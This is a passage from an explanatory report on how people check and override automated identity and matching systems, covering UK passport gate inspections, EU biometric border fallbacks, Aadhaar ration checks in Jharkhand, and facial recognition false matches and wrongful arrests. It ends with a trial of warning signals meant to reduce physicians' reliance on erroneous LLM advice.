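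Three months also seems a short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and searched less actively when it was off. If so, they could perhaps reverse the habit quickly by working without the software from time to time. Testing the same doctors on a fixed set of recorded colonoscopies, before they start using the software and at intervals afterwards, would distinguish a change in the doctors from a change in their patients or workload.

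## What inspections and field studies of identity checks found

Researchers studying hospital overrides can start from a computer log. Much of what the public knows about officers' work at British passport gates comes from inspectors, who first interviewed the officers and later watched them.

### Three officers at the gates

The British Border Force assigns officers to three roles around its gates. A *roving officer* moves along the queue looking for people who need a closer check, especially children who may be victims of trafficking. A *monitoring officer* watches the gates on a screen. A *referrals officer* sits at the desk and checks travellers the gates have refused. Airports usually also supply hosts, who show people how to use the gates.

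The Home Office's *E-passport gates* (2019), a manual for officers that the department released with many passages blacked out, requires a monitoring officer and a referrals officer to be present before staff open the gates, but only "where local arrangements are that both are required". An airport without a dedicated referrals officer can write its own procedure for refused travellers. To run, the software requires only that an authorised user has logged in at the monitoring terminal, which doesn't prove that anyone is watching the screen or sitting at the desk.

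The manual recommends no more than 30 minutes of continuous monitoring and sets an upper limit of one hour. That fits the vigilance studies Bainbridge cited.

### What the monitoring officer can stop

According to the manual, a monitoring officer is not a "machine minder" and "can and should override the system". The officer can close a gate on someone who tries to force the doors or follow another traveller through. The officer can also reject a traveller who seems suspicious, or stop one whom the gate has already accepted. When the gates are too busy for that, the officer asks the traveller to wait for the referrals officer.

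It is less clear whether the monitoring officer can admit someone the gate has refused. The officer can open gates by hand. The manual also mentions a discretionary decision when an exit gate stays shut because the faces do not match, but the Home Office blacked out the passages that describe the choices. According to Dann's letter to travellers, an officer must check refused passengers at a referrals desk, so the monitoring officer probably cannot simply let them in.

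An officer has to notice something wrong before stopping anyone. Neal (2022) reports in *An inspection of ePassport gates* that in 2017 Border Force raised the number of gates one officer could watch from five to ten, after automating many of the officer's decisions. At larger sites, the officer's main remaining tasks were to make sure only one person used a gate at a time, respond to watchlist alerts and report faults. New officers learned the job from a colleague in about an hour.

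Those tasks did not include comparing each face with its passport photograph. The manual tells officers to look out for people posing as eligible travellers, but an officer watching ten gates has little time to study any one face, so even a diligent officer could miss a false match.

At sites with five gates or fewer, which do not need a roving officer, the monitoring officer also had to approve each child aged 12 to 17. The officer could watch the queue for an accompanying adult or compare surnames. Neal doubted this was realistic, because some monitoring officers had no direct view of the gates and no way to talk to the hosts.

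Officers can respond well to a fault they can see. Neal reports that the exit doors of a gate at Stansted stuck open during the 2023 re-inspection. A monitoring officer noticed at once, left the desk and stopped a traveller until a colleague had confirmed that the gate had cleared the last person to leave it. Guidance advises officers not to leave their station, but leaving it may have prevented someone from entering unchecked. Bainbridge had recommended building systems that fail obviously, as this gate did. Officers get no such sign when a gate mistakes an impostor for the passport's owner, because it opens as usual.

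The manual also states that the Home Office will not hold monitoring officers responsible for the system's errors. This is fair to officers, who cannot see how the software reached its result, but it could also make them less watchful. The students in Skitka's study made more errors when they felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility.

### Long shifts and missing radios

The first inspection took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when inspectors could not properly observe the gates and relied largely on interviews and documents. Officers said that colleagues rarely kept to the time limits and that monitoring for two or three hours was not uncommon. One officer still felt effective after three or four hours, while another found it hard to concentrate after two.

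The Home Office accepted in its *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* that the limit should be one hour, and said it had reissued the instructions. It later marked the recommendation as closed. In May 2023, inspectors spent a day at each of Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted, and found that reissuing the instructions had not been enough.

| Rule or recommendation | What inspectors found in 2023 |
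|---|---|
| Monitor for 30 minutes, or an hour at most | 1 hour 45 minutes at Stansted; almost two hours at Luton, according to an officer |
| Two or more roving officers for more than ten gates | One at each airport, even with 30 gates open at Stansted |
| A roving officer always present at large sites | Sometimes none at Stansted, according to staff and managers |
| Referrals officers to consider using face-matching equipment | No use seen at any of the three airports |

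Three one-day visits cannot show what happens at every airport. But officers would usually follow the rules more closely when they know that inspectors are watching, so shifts on other days were probably no shorter. Old rosters at Luton also showed that monitoring for more than an hour was common.

The evidence on whether referrals desks were staffed is less consistent. Neal reports in one chapter that inspectors saw referrals desks at Heathrow unstaffed for a significant period, but writes in another that a referrals officer was always in post at all three airports. These could both be true if some desks were empty while an officer worked at another, but he does not explain the difference. He also contradicts himself about Luton, writing in one passage that referrals officers had no radios and in another that they did.

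The lack of radios caused trouble at the other two airports. At Heathrow, a referrals officer with neither a radio nor a desk telephone dealt with a traveller who was the subject of an official alert. The monitoring officer had to call the managers on a mobile phone, and one arrived eight minutes later and asked whether somebody had called. At Stansted, referrals officers left their desks to knock on the managers' window, sometimes without securing the barrier behind them.

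Poor communication also weakens the check itself. The monitoring officer is supposed to tell the referrals officer why a gate refused someone and pass on any concerns. Officers who have to shout across a busy hall, within earshot of travellers, may leave some of that out.

It can also be unclear which officer is responsible for a check. One roving officer at Heathrow spoke to no passengers in the 20 minutes that inspectors watched, and thought that the monitoring officer would notice unaccompanied children. If the monitoring officer assumed that the roving officer had already checked them, nobody would stop a child travelling alone.

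### At the referrals desk

Neal's first report quotes an instruction that officers at the referrals desk must assume anyone a gate refuses may be an impostor, and remember that failed face comparisons account for up to 75% of refusals. This should discourage the habit of explaining refusals away, which worried Howard and colleagues.

The instruction is hard to follow when a large share of refusals are unrelated to faces. Old immigration records sent so many people to the desks at Luton that it often needed four referrals officers, and Stansted had six during the visit. Managers at Stansted said that casework had risen by 400% since Britain left the European Union, mostly because of referrals from the gates. An officer who spends a shift clearing people with outdated records gets little practice at spotting impostors and has less time to examine the few people who might be impostors.

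Referrals officers can use a second face-matching system, called Imposter Detection Equipment, at the desk. Under normal conditions they should use it on everyone the gates reject. In the first inspection, officers said that they regularly did. In the second, inspectors saw nobody use it. Neal was surprised, though he suggests that officers may not have needed it for travellers with outdated records. This difference between the inspections is a reason to be wary of what staff report about their own checks.

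Until 2021, managers received a breakdown of why the gates had refused people, including how many had failed the face comparison. After a change of computer system, the weekly report gave only the total number of passengers and the number referred, so they could no longer see how often the face comparison had failed.

Neither inspection could establish how many impostors got through. Home Office data included few cases of gates letting people through by mistake, most of them attributed to gate failures. But staff can record a mistake only if someone notices it. Testers carrying other people's passports could measure how often the gates and officers let them in.

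### When all the gates close

On the evening of 7 May 2024, a network fault stopped passport gates across the country. The Independent reported that it was the second gate failure in two weeks. Border Force moved all available staff to the manual desks, and passengers at many airports reported queues of more than an hour, according to Computer Weekly. The fallback kept the border open, but queue lengths don't show how carefully officers compared faces that night.

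Switching completely to manual checks becomes harder as an agency relies more on its gates. When Border Force asked for money for more gates in 2016, it expected passenger numbers to grow by 5% a year and its workforce to shrink by 11% by 2020. The gates let fewer officers handle more people on an ordinary day, but during an outage the same officers have to check everyone by hand.

Border Force also closes gates that are working. Managers may do this under the manual if a monitoring or referrals officer is called away, or if so few gates work that the staff would be more useful at the desks. During the pandemic, some airports turned their gates off because officers had to check health forms that the gates could not read.

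Border Force suspended the gates at Heathrow Terminal 2 on 13 September 2020, after the airport had withdrawn its hosts to save money and several passengers had entered gates carrying babies. The airport provided four or five staff, and the gates reopened two days later. Officers elsewhere said that good hosts cut referrals by half, so removing these inexpensive staff can create a lot of work for the officers who handle referrals.

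In Glasgow, officers closed the gates for certain high-risk flights and examined every passenger themselves. They told inspectors that this had helped them identify potential victims of modern slavery. A face comparison would not find most of those victims, because a trafficked person may be travelling on their own passport.

### What had changed by 2026

The Home Office responded to the re-inspection in early 2024. It again accepted the one-hour limit, "bearing in mind the need to maintain business delivery", and set a deadline of 31 March 2024. It only partly accepted the recommendation to give every officer a radio, leaving the decision for each site to a later review. It also announced a new data source with daily, weekly and monthly trends for each gate.

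Outdated records were still causing problems two years later. Tuckett (2026) reports in *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* that Border Force issued instructions in October 2025 for removing old entries at the border. But staff kept telling inspectors about needless stops, which suggested that few knew about the process. Travellers may not be able to help either, because Border Force does not always explain why a gate refused them.

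Tuckett's inspection of decisions to refuse entry found that some officers who wanted to examine a passenger further felt pressure from managers to admit them, because managers had to report long queues to their superiors while refusals attracted less attention. Tuckett concluded that some passengers had escaped further examination even though officers thought it necessary. The inspection did not cover gate staffing, so it does not show whether monitoring shifts have become shorter.

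His team also read the files of 100 people who had been refused entry and found no obviously wrong decision. These files did not cover people whom officers had admitted but should have refused. In a staff survey, 68% of those who answered the question said they had received no feedback on their refusals work in the previous six months, so officers had little chance to learn from their decisions. Some officers at quieter ports said their skills had faded because they had too few cases, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

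Border Force is meanwhile extending the use of gates. Children can now use them from age eight, and eligible travellers at participating airports can pass through without showing a passport, according to the government's *Guide to faster travel through the UK border*. Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates* describes a three-week trial at Manchester in October 2025, in which gates matched the faces of British passport holders with government databases. Burt (2026) reports in *Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates* that the new gates are in use at East Midlands Airport and should spread across the country by early 2027.

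Passport-free gates should reduce refusals caused by damaged chips or badly placed passports. But they may raise the risk of a false match if each gate has to search many stored faces. Officers will also have fewer conversations with travellers. More than half of refusals with a recorded reason came from doubts about whether someone was a genuine visitor, which officers usually test by asking questions. When Tuckett reported in June 2026, the Home Office had not decided what officers at a contactless border would do.

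### The EU Entry/Exit System

Border authorities using the European Union's Entry/Exit System also had to fall back on simpler checks in its first months, often because of queues. Recording a face image and fingerprints takes longer than stamping a passport. For the first 150 days after the full launch in April 2026, authorities could stop collecting biometrics for up to six hours at a time.

They used that option during the summer. Macdonald (2026), in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, describes authorities who felt forced to switch the system off when too many people arrived at once. In July, the EU rejected requests from airports and airlines to suspend the system altogether, although it acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots" (Corry, 2026, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*).

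When border posts switch off biometrics because of a queue, they have no fingerprints or face images to upload later, unlike under the fallback for a technical failure. A first-time visitor who enters during a suspension will have to register on a later trip, so the suspension only postpones part of the queue. Until then, the system cannot use biometrics to detect if that person returns under another name.

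The power to suspend biometrics expired on 6 September. Waits averaged 13 minutes that day, but queues had reached two and a half hours in Prague and 41 minutes at Paris Charles de Gaulle, according to *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY* (Corry, 2026). A few crowded hours at one terminal barely change the average, so it is a poor guide to whether an airport needs a fallback.

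Pasola explained in *Entry/Exit System update* that airports could no longer officially pause the checks. But EU officials soon informally allowed nine countries to delay full biometric checks indefinitely, according to Liang's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (2026). The nine included France, Germany and Italy, and the reasons included technical problems and fear of delays, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks* (2026). A six-hour emergency measure had in effect become open-ended, with no public deadline.

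These reports show that authorities used the fallback and why, but not how many travellers entered without biometric checks or whether officers missed anyone they should have stopped.

### Food rations in Jharkhand

A traveller refused at a gate usually loses some time, but a poor family in India can lose part of its food when an identity check fails. Aadhaar, the national identity system, links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. To collect subsidised grain, someone from the household typically puts a finger on a scanner in a ration shop, and the system compares the print with the record for that person's number.

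Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the effects of the fingerprint requirement in the state of Jharkhand in their paper *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. The state introduced the requirement in a random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries, so the economists could compare places that already had it with similar places that did not. Neither the British inspectors nor the reporters at European airports could make such a comparison.

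The requirement alone did not reduce the theft of grain on average, and it made collecting rations slightly more costly for beneficiaries. The average household received about as much as before. But among the roughly 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, the value of benefits fell by about 10%. Averaged over all households, that loss is a little over 2%, which is easy to miss.

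These households' main problem was a missing link between two records, which better fingerprint matching would not have solved. The outdated immigration records in Britain caused a similar problem, but a traveller at Luton had an officer nearby who could look into it, while a family in Jharkhand depended on the shopkeeper.

The state later used the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Theft then fell substantially, but so did the amount that beneficiaries received. Shopkeepers who had sold grain illegally got smaller deliveries and passed some of the shortage on to customers. This second change was not randomised in the same way, so its effects are less certain.

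The rules allowed some exceptions. Some shops with poor internet connections could work offline, and a customer whose fingerprint failed might receive a one-time code by phone. There was an outcry when an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand died after her family had lost its ration card, though officials disputed that hunger had caused her death. In October 2017, after the outcry, the central government told states not to deny anyone food because of a missing Aadhaar number or a failed check. Shopkeepers were to hand over the grain and record the exception.

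It is hard to tell how often shopkeepers used these exceptions. Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and colleagues surveyed households in Jharkhand in mid-2017 and still found people going without rations in villages where the fingerprint check was compulsory, so the exceptions available then did not reach everyone. A register of exceptions would not have listed these people, because a shopkeeper who sends someone home has no exception to record. Shopkeepers also had reason to be cautious about granting exceptions, since grain handed out without an electronic record could look stolen.

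India has since moved towards face recognition. From July 2025, the central government required it before village childcare centres handed out take-home rations for young children and for pregnant and breastfeeding women. This could help people whose fingerprints have worn away through manual work. But it needs a working phone, a connection and a usable photograph on record, and it does not help people whose records are not linked. The experiment in Jharkhand tested fingerprints, so its figures do not apply directly to the new checks.

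### A courier locked out of his account

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, began delivering for Uber Eats in 2019. The app sometimes asked couriers for a selfie, which software compared with the photograph on their account. In 2021 Uber removed him from the platform after failed checks, citing continued mismatches between his photographs. Manjang brought a race discrimination claim with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a drivers' union.

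Uber maintained that its process included "robust human review" and that automated face verification was not the reason he lost access. The Commission was concerned that nobody had told him his account was being deactivated or given him a clear and effective way to challenge the technology. If reviewers did look at his photographs, they may have known the software had already rejected them. In laboratory experiments, people who know this are more likely to reject a true match.

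Uber settled the case in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, so no tribunal decided whether the software had discriminated or what the reviewers had done wrong. Manjang had his account back and was delivering for Uber Eats again by then. The case cannot show how often couriers lose work this way, because those who give up or find another job leave no public record.

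## What happened when staff checked watchlist matches

Unlike a courier who fails a selfie check, someone flagged by a watchlist camera may not know they were checked until a police officer or shop manager approaches them. The main protection against a false match is therefore the person who reviews the alert first.

### From alert to approach

British police use *live facial recognition*, in which cameras compare people with a watchlist as they walk past. The policy of the government's immigration enforcement teams, Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, uses the same definitions as police forces. A deployment goes roughly as follows:

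1. Software compares each face in the video with the watchlist and raises an alert if a similarity score is high enough.
2. An *engagement officer* compares the camera's image with the watchlist photograph, with help from the system's operator if necessary.
3. The officer decides whether to approach the person.
4. If the officer does so, a conversation or an identity document should settle who the person is.

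The policy calls the human assessment of an alert *adjudication*. Officers must consider the person (who may have aged since the photograph was taken), the system and the surroundings (which may be poorly lit).

The third step adds a source of error that a passport gate doesn't have. The officer has to use the image to find the person in a moving crowd, and can pick out the wrong one even if the software was right. The fourth step should catch earlier mistakes, but only after the officer has stopped an innocent person.

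Staff checks don't always catch false matches quickly. According to South West Londoner, officers in London held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, although he showed them several identity documents. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. The documents should have outweighed a resemblance between two photographs, but the officers seem to have treated the alert as stronger evidence.

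### The London trials of 2018 and 2019

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched operators at work in six trials by the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, known as the Met. Their 2019 report follows 42 matches from the alert to the street:

| What happened | Matches |
|---|---|
| Operators judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
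| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the software made 30 errors in the 38 cases with a known result, and operators caught just over half of them. Officers did not stop those 16 people, and nobody established their identities, so operators may have overridden some correct matches.

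Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene" among the officers. An alert seemed to create an expectation that someone would act on it, even though most alerts in these trials were false. The Met put its error rate at about one in 1,000, but that was a share of all the faces scanned, most of which never produced an alert.

### Ten false alerts in a year

The Met's recent figures are far better. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The system wrongly flagged ten people in that time, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Officers spoke briefly to six of them and did not stop the other four, and no false alert led to an arrest. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live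 facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces for the whole of 2025.

The error rate still depends heavily on whether false alerts are counted as a share of faces scanned or of alerts. Ten false alerts among three million faces is 0.0003%. South West Londoner reports that 0.56% of alerts were false in 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. The 2020 figure is based on only a handful of alerts, because the Met rarely used the cameras that year. If ten to 12 false alerts were 0.56% of the total, there were about 1,800 to 2,100 alerts in a year, but this is only an estimate because the periods don't match exactly.

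Officers apparently didn't get much better at spotting false matches. They left alone four of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25, while operators in the earlier trials rejected 16 of about 30 false matches. These numbers are too small to show whether officers did better or worse, and some of the four may have walked off before anyone reached them. Most of the fall in mistaken stops must have come from better software, stricter thresholds or better images, which left officers with very few false alerts.

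With about 1,800 alerts and ten errors, the override formula given earlier allows officers almost no mistakes. If they correctly rejected four false alerts, they would have lowered the system's accuracy by wrongly dismissing more than four correct ones. The Met's count of false alerts doesn't show whether they did. Dismissing a correct alert may let a wanted person go, whereas accepting a false one usually delays a stranger by a few minutes, though Thompson was delayed for half an hour and threatened with arrest.

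The count also depends partly on the officers' own judgement. An identity check can show that an alert was false, but if officers don't stop the person, they have only their comparison of the images. The count cannot include wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. Eight in ten is compatible with chance, by a standard test, if black people made up at least about 44% of those at risk of a false alert. They made up 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census, so whether the Met is right depends on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlists. Face-matching software tends to confuse people who look alike, so a watchlist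 with many black faces would produce more false alerts about black passers-by.

Big Brother Watch (2025), a British privacy group, also objected that most of the people flagged were not the serious wanted criminals whom police describe. The 962 arrests would be about half of the estimated alerts. However, an alert can be correct without leading to an arrest, for example if the person is on the list because of court-ordered restrictions. The criticism is therefore more about who belongs on a watchlist than how well staff check matches.

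In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green Party member of the London Assembly, presents her own tracking of the deployments as an alternative to the Met's account. Outsiders working from published deployment records can count the alerts again, but they can't compare the faces again or see why an officer rejected a match. The Essex researchers could do both when they watched the operators.

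Staff will soon have more alerts to check. Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026) reports that the Met plans to mount cameras on lampposts and similar structures across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, after a six-month pilot in Croydon.

### Two checkers in New Zealand supermarkets

Shops have less power than police to establish who someone is, so checking a match before approaching the person matters more. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, tested live facial recognition in 2024 to spot people who had stolen from its shops or threatened staff. Two trained staff members had to verify each match, according to the NZ Herald. European Union law also requires two people to confirm some matches.

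The trial scanned 225.9 million faces in 25 supermarkets, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. The system raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,200 of them, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. Staff did not confirm the other 542 (31%). Some of these were presumably false matches, and others may have been correct matches that staff could not verify before the shopper left.

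The number of faces scanned works out at around 40,000 per shop per day, far more than a supermarket's likely number of customers, so the cameras must have scanned the same people repeatedly. A shopper's risk of a false alert on one visit was therefore higher than the risk per scan.

Requiring a second checker to agree should reduce the number of false matches accepted, but it will also cause more correct ones to be rejected. Suppose each checker, working alone, accepts 30% of false matches and 80% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, together they accept 9% of the false matches (0.3 × 0.3) and 64% of the correct ones (0.8 × 0.8). Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because both see the same two similar faces and know that the software has matched them. If the second checker also knows that the first accepted the match, the extra check may change very few decisions.

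Having two checkers did not prevent every mistake. In April 2024, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua mistook a Māori woman for someone the shop had banned, and Foodstuffs blamed human error. The count of confirmed alerts can't show how many such mistakes there were, because it includes false matches that staff confirmed. The company also can't count an error unless the person wrongly asked to leave complains.

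New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner ran an inquiry alongside the trial. Its report, *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025), found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. The intrusion was high because the cameras captured every visitor's face, but the inquiry considered it acceptable given the safeguards. The Office's announcement, *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, also concluded that the trial had reduced serious violence, though concerns remained about bias against Māori and Pacific people.

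Writing for a civil liberties group in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen was more critical, arguing that the accuracy findings in the inquiry's report should count against wider use in shops. She and the regulator could agree on the numbers, since a trial can reduce violence and still lead staff to accuse innocent shoppers, with the benefits and the harm falling on different people.

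### Approaching the wrong customer

In early 2026, three members of staff approached Warren Rajah, a regular customer at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London, and told him to leave. The shop used Facewatch, a company that runs a shared watchlist for retailers. According to Asian Trader, Sainsbury's said the system had correctly detected an offender entering the shop, but staff then approached the wrong person. Facewatch also blamed human error and said Rajah was not on its database.

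If the companies are right, the third step failed. A manager may compare two images on a screen correctly, then walk into a busy shop and approach the wrong person. More accurate software wouldn't prevent that. Staff could take the photograph with them and check it against the customer, or have a second person confirm that they are approaching the customer in the image.

Rajah had no easy way to correct the mistake on the spot. According to Eastern Eye, he had to send Facewatch, the face-matching company, a photograph and a copy of his passport to find out whether it held any data on him. "Why should I be proving I am innocent to them?" he asked.

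Sainsbury's said this was the first time a store manager had wrongly approached a shopper, according to Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*. In August, another London branch ejected a customer, Matt Arnold. OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes this as a false identification by the system. Sainsbury's told Asian Trader that a later incident, apparently Arnold's, was again due to human error. It also said Facewatch was 99.98% accurate and that a trained manager reviewed every match.

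The database entry also describes the system's output as a necessary part of what went wrong, even if staff contributed. That is fair in both cases, because staff who approach the wrong customer have made a human error, but without an alert they would probably have had no reason to approach anyone. The software's 99.98% figure doesn't measure how often shops accuse the wrong person.

Sainsbury's asks Facewatch to suspend the system in a store while it investigates a complaint. In the meantime, the store relies on ordinary security and has time to retrain staff.

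### From a search result to an arrest

Police also use face recognition after a crime, when they search stored photographs for someone caught on camera. The British government guide *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes two human checks. A trained operator reviews the list of similar faces and decides whether any is a match. An investigating officer then makes further checks. Police are not searching a crowd and are usually not in a rush, so they can look for evidence unrelated to the face.

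Police in Florida didn't thoroughly check a match before they arrested Robert Dillon, according to his lawsuit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, represents him, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) details his allegations.

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used a phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had the picture searched and told the investigating officer that it was a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

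That did not mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. The complaint says one database available to the sheriff's office held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. A search of that database with a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching each image would still produce about 38 false matches on average. If the suspect was not in the database, every match would be wrong.

The officer telephoned Dillon, who said he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and had never visited Jacksonville Beach. The officer then arranged a lineup of six photographs for the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". A judge signed an arrest warrant in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later.

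The table lists checks that could have cleared him.

| Available check | What police did, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| Search with a better image from the video file | Used photographs of a screen |
| Ask how many other people the search had returned, and with what scores | Did not ask |
| Compare Dillon's scar, from his hairline to his nose, with the footage | Made no comparison, although he had mentioned the scar |
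| Look for his vehicles in licence plate records | Found neither vehicle in the county over three days, but left this out of the warrant application |
| Ask how a man from Fort Myers could be a regular customer, as the manager had described the suspect | Left out both facts |
| Trace the suspect's order and payment | Did not request the records |
| Show the photographs to the girl | Showed them only to the manager, who had not seen the whole incident |

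The officer did carry out some of these checks, including speaking to Dillon and requesting the licence plate search, but he didn't let the results count against the match. A rule that only required him to look for more evidence might have changed nothing, but if he'd had to give the judge any evidence against the match, the judge would have seen the conflict.

The lineup gave only weak support to the match. The software looks for faces similar to the suspect's, so an innocent person it finds will resemble him. Police then choose the other photographs for their likeness to that person, so the people in them may look less like the real suspect. A witness is therefore likely to choose the software's candidate even if he is innocent. The manager said she knew the suspect as a customer, which might have helped her recognise him, but she saw the photographs more than two months after the incident.

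The complaint says witnesses chose the wrong person from such lineups in more than half of 15 known wrongful arrests. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo lineup.

The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that treated search results as leads and required the department to make its "own identity determination". The policy did not explain how to make one, so an officer could have believed that the lineup satisfied the requirement.

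Each agency could also say that another was responsible. The police department said that the State Attorney alone decided whether to issue the warrant. The sheriff said that he would probably throw out an officer who offered a face match as the grounds for an arrest, though his own office had supplied the match. The deputy who arrested Dillon told him that the deputy's county wasn't running the investigation. The complaint presents only Dillon's side, but the officials' statements suggest that several people thought properly checking the match was somebody else's job.

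### Two more Jacksonville cases

News reports in June 2026 said the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had arrested Jalil Richardson, from Charlotte, North Carolina, over a car theft in Florida. His lawyer had work records placing him in Charlotte at the time. Prosecutors told Action News Jax that face recognition had helped produce the wrong suspect in both his case and Dillon's. Dillon's complaint says Richardson's case also involved a photo lineup after the face search, which would not have been an independent check on the software.

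Richardson said he spent over 50 days in jail and that nobody had tried to find out whether he had been in Florida. A call to his employer might have raised doubts before the arrest. The sheriff's office said the face search was only one part of the investigation.

A third case became public in September. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the arrest of a 38-year-old man, identified only as Nick, whose ordeal cost him $45,000. A Jacksonville deputy arrested him while investigating someone soliciting a child online. The deputy relied on face recognition instead of investigating fully, according to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026). Prosecutors left her off their list of officers whose testimony may be unreliable because it is generally for dishonesty, not mistakes.

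In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) attributes the failures to police who treated candidate matches as grounds for arrest instead of leads. Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist, told News4JAX that investigators can avoid mistaken arrests by applying proper standards (*Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO*, 2026). But Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Action News Jax that the technology is "simply too dangerous for law enforcement to be using at all".

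The checks that would have cleared Dillon and Richardson were ordinary police work, which supports Liebschutz. Schwartz can reply that officers relied on the software despite existing warnings against doing so. In a similar dispute in Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective over his arrest for cheque fraud in 2024. The detective's department also treated face matches only as leads, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI.

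### How many wrongful arrests

Published counts of wrongful arrests in the United States range from seven to more than two dozen. Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, gave the figure of seven in an earlier article. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of March 2026. After Richardson's case, Futurism quoted Schwartz as saying there were 14. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 in June. News4JAX attributed "more than two dozen" to Dillon's lawyers, but the lawyers' court filing also gives 15.

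Timing explains part of the difference. Police in Maryland had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Timing alone can't explain the count of nine, though, because at least 11 of the cases named in Dillon's complaint were public by the end of March 2026. The federation may have used a stricter definition or missed some cases.

The number of wrongful arrests depends on the definition used, because several people and systems can contribute to one arrest. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists Jason Killinger, who was arrested in Reno in 2023 after a casino's own system flagged him. A count limited to searches by police would exclude him. Adding Nick and Osorio, whom the ACLU's published lists do not name, would bring the list's total to at least 17.

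Even a complete list of known cases wouldn't show how often the human check fails. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be one in about 670 if police had made 10,000 searches, but one in about 67,000 if they had made a million. At least 196 agencies had access to the Florida database alone in 2022. The list would also omit searches in which an operator rejected every candidate or an investigator quickly ruled one out, because correct overrides rarely make the news.

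The known cases also over-represent people who could prove their innocence. Dillon lived across the state, Richardson had work records and Osorio could show that he was not at the bank. A man who lived near the crime and was home alone would have had much more trouble proving his innocence. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015, maintained that the software had picked the wrong man. A court convicted him without giving him enough information about the search to challenge it, so his case can't confidently be counted as a correct or a false match.

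## Trials of designs meant to improve overrides

The police department that had Robert Dillon arrested already had a written policy that face matches were only leads. Telling people to check a result does not ensure they check it well, so some researchers have tested changes to what the software shows, when it shows it and how much effort an override takes.

A better design would lead people to reject more of the system's wrong outputs or fewer of its right ones. It is hard to improve one without worsening the other, because a design that makes doctors more sceptical of bad advice may also make them more sceptical of good advice. A trial that reports only overall accuracy can hide this trade-off.

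### Warning signals

In their first trial, Qazi and colleagues found that planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. They tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

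One group saw only the recommendations. When physicians in the other group opened a recommendation, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a percentage and a traffic light that rated that recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light's colour depended on the average confidence rating that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) gave the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

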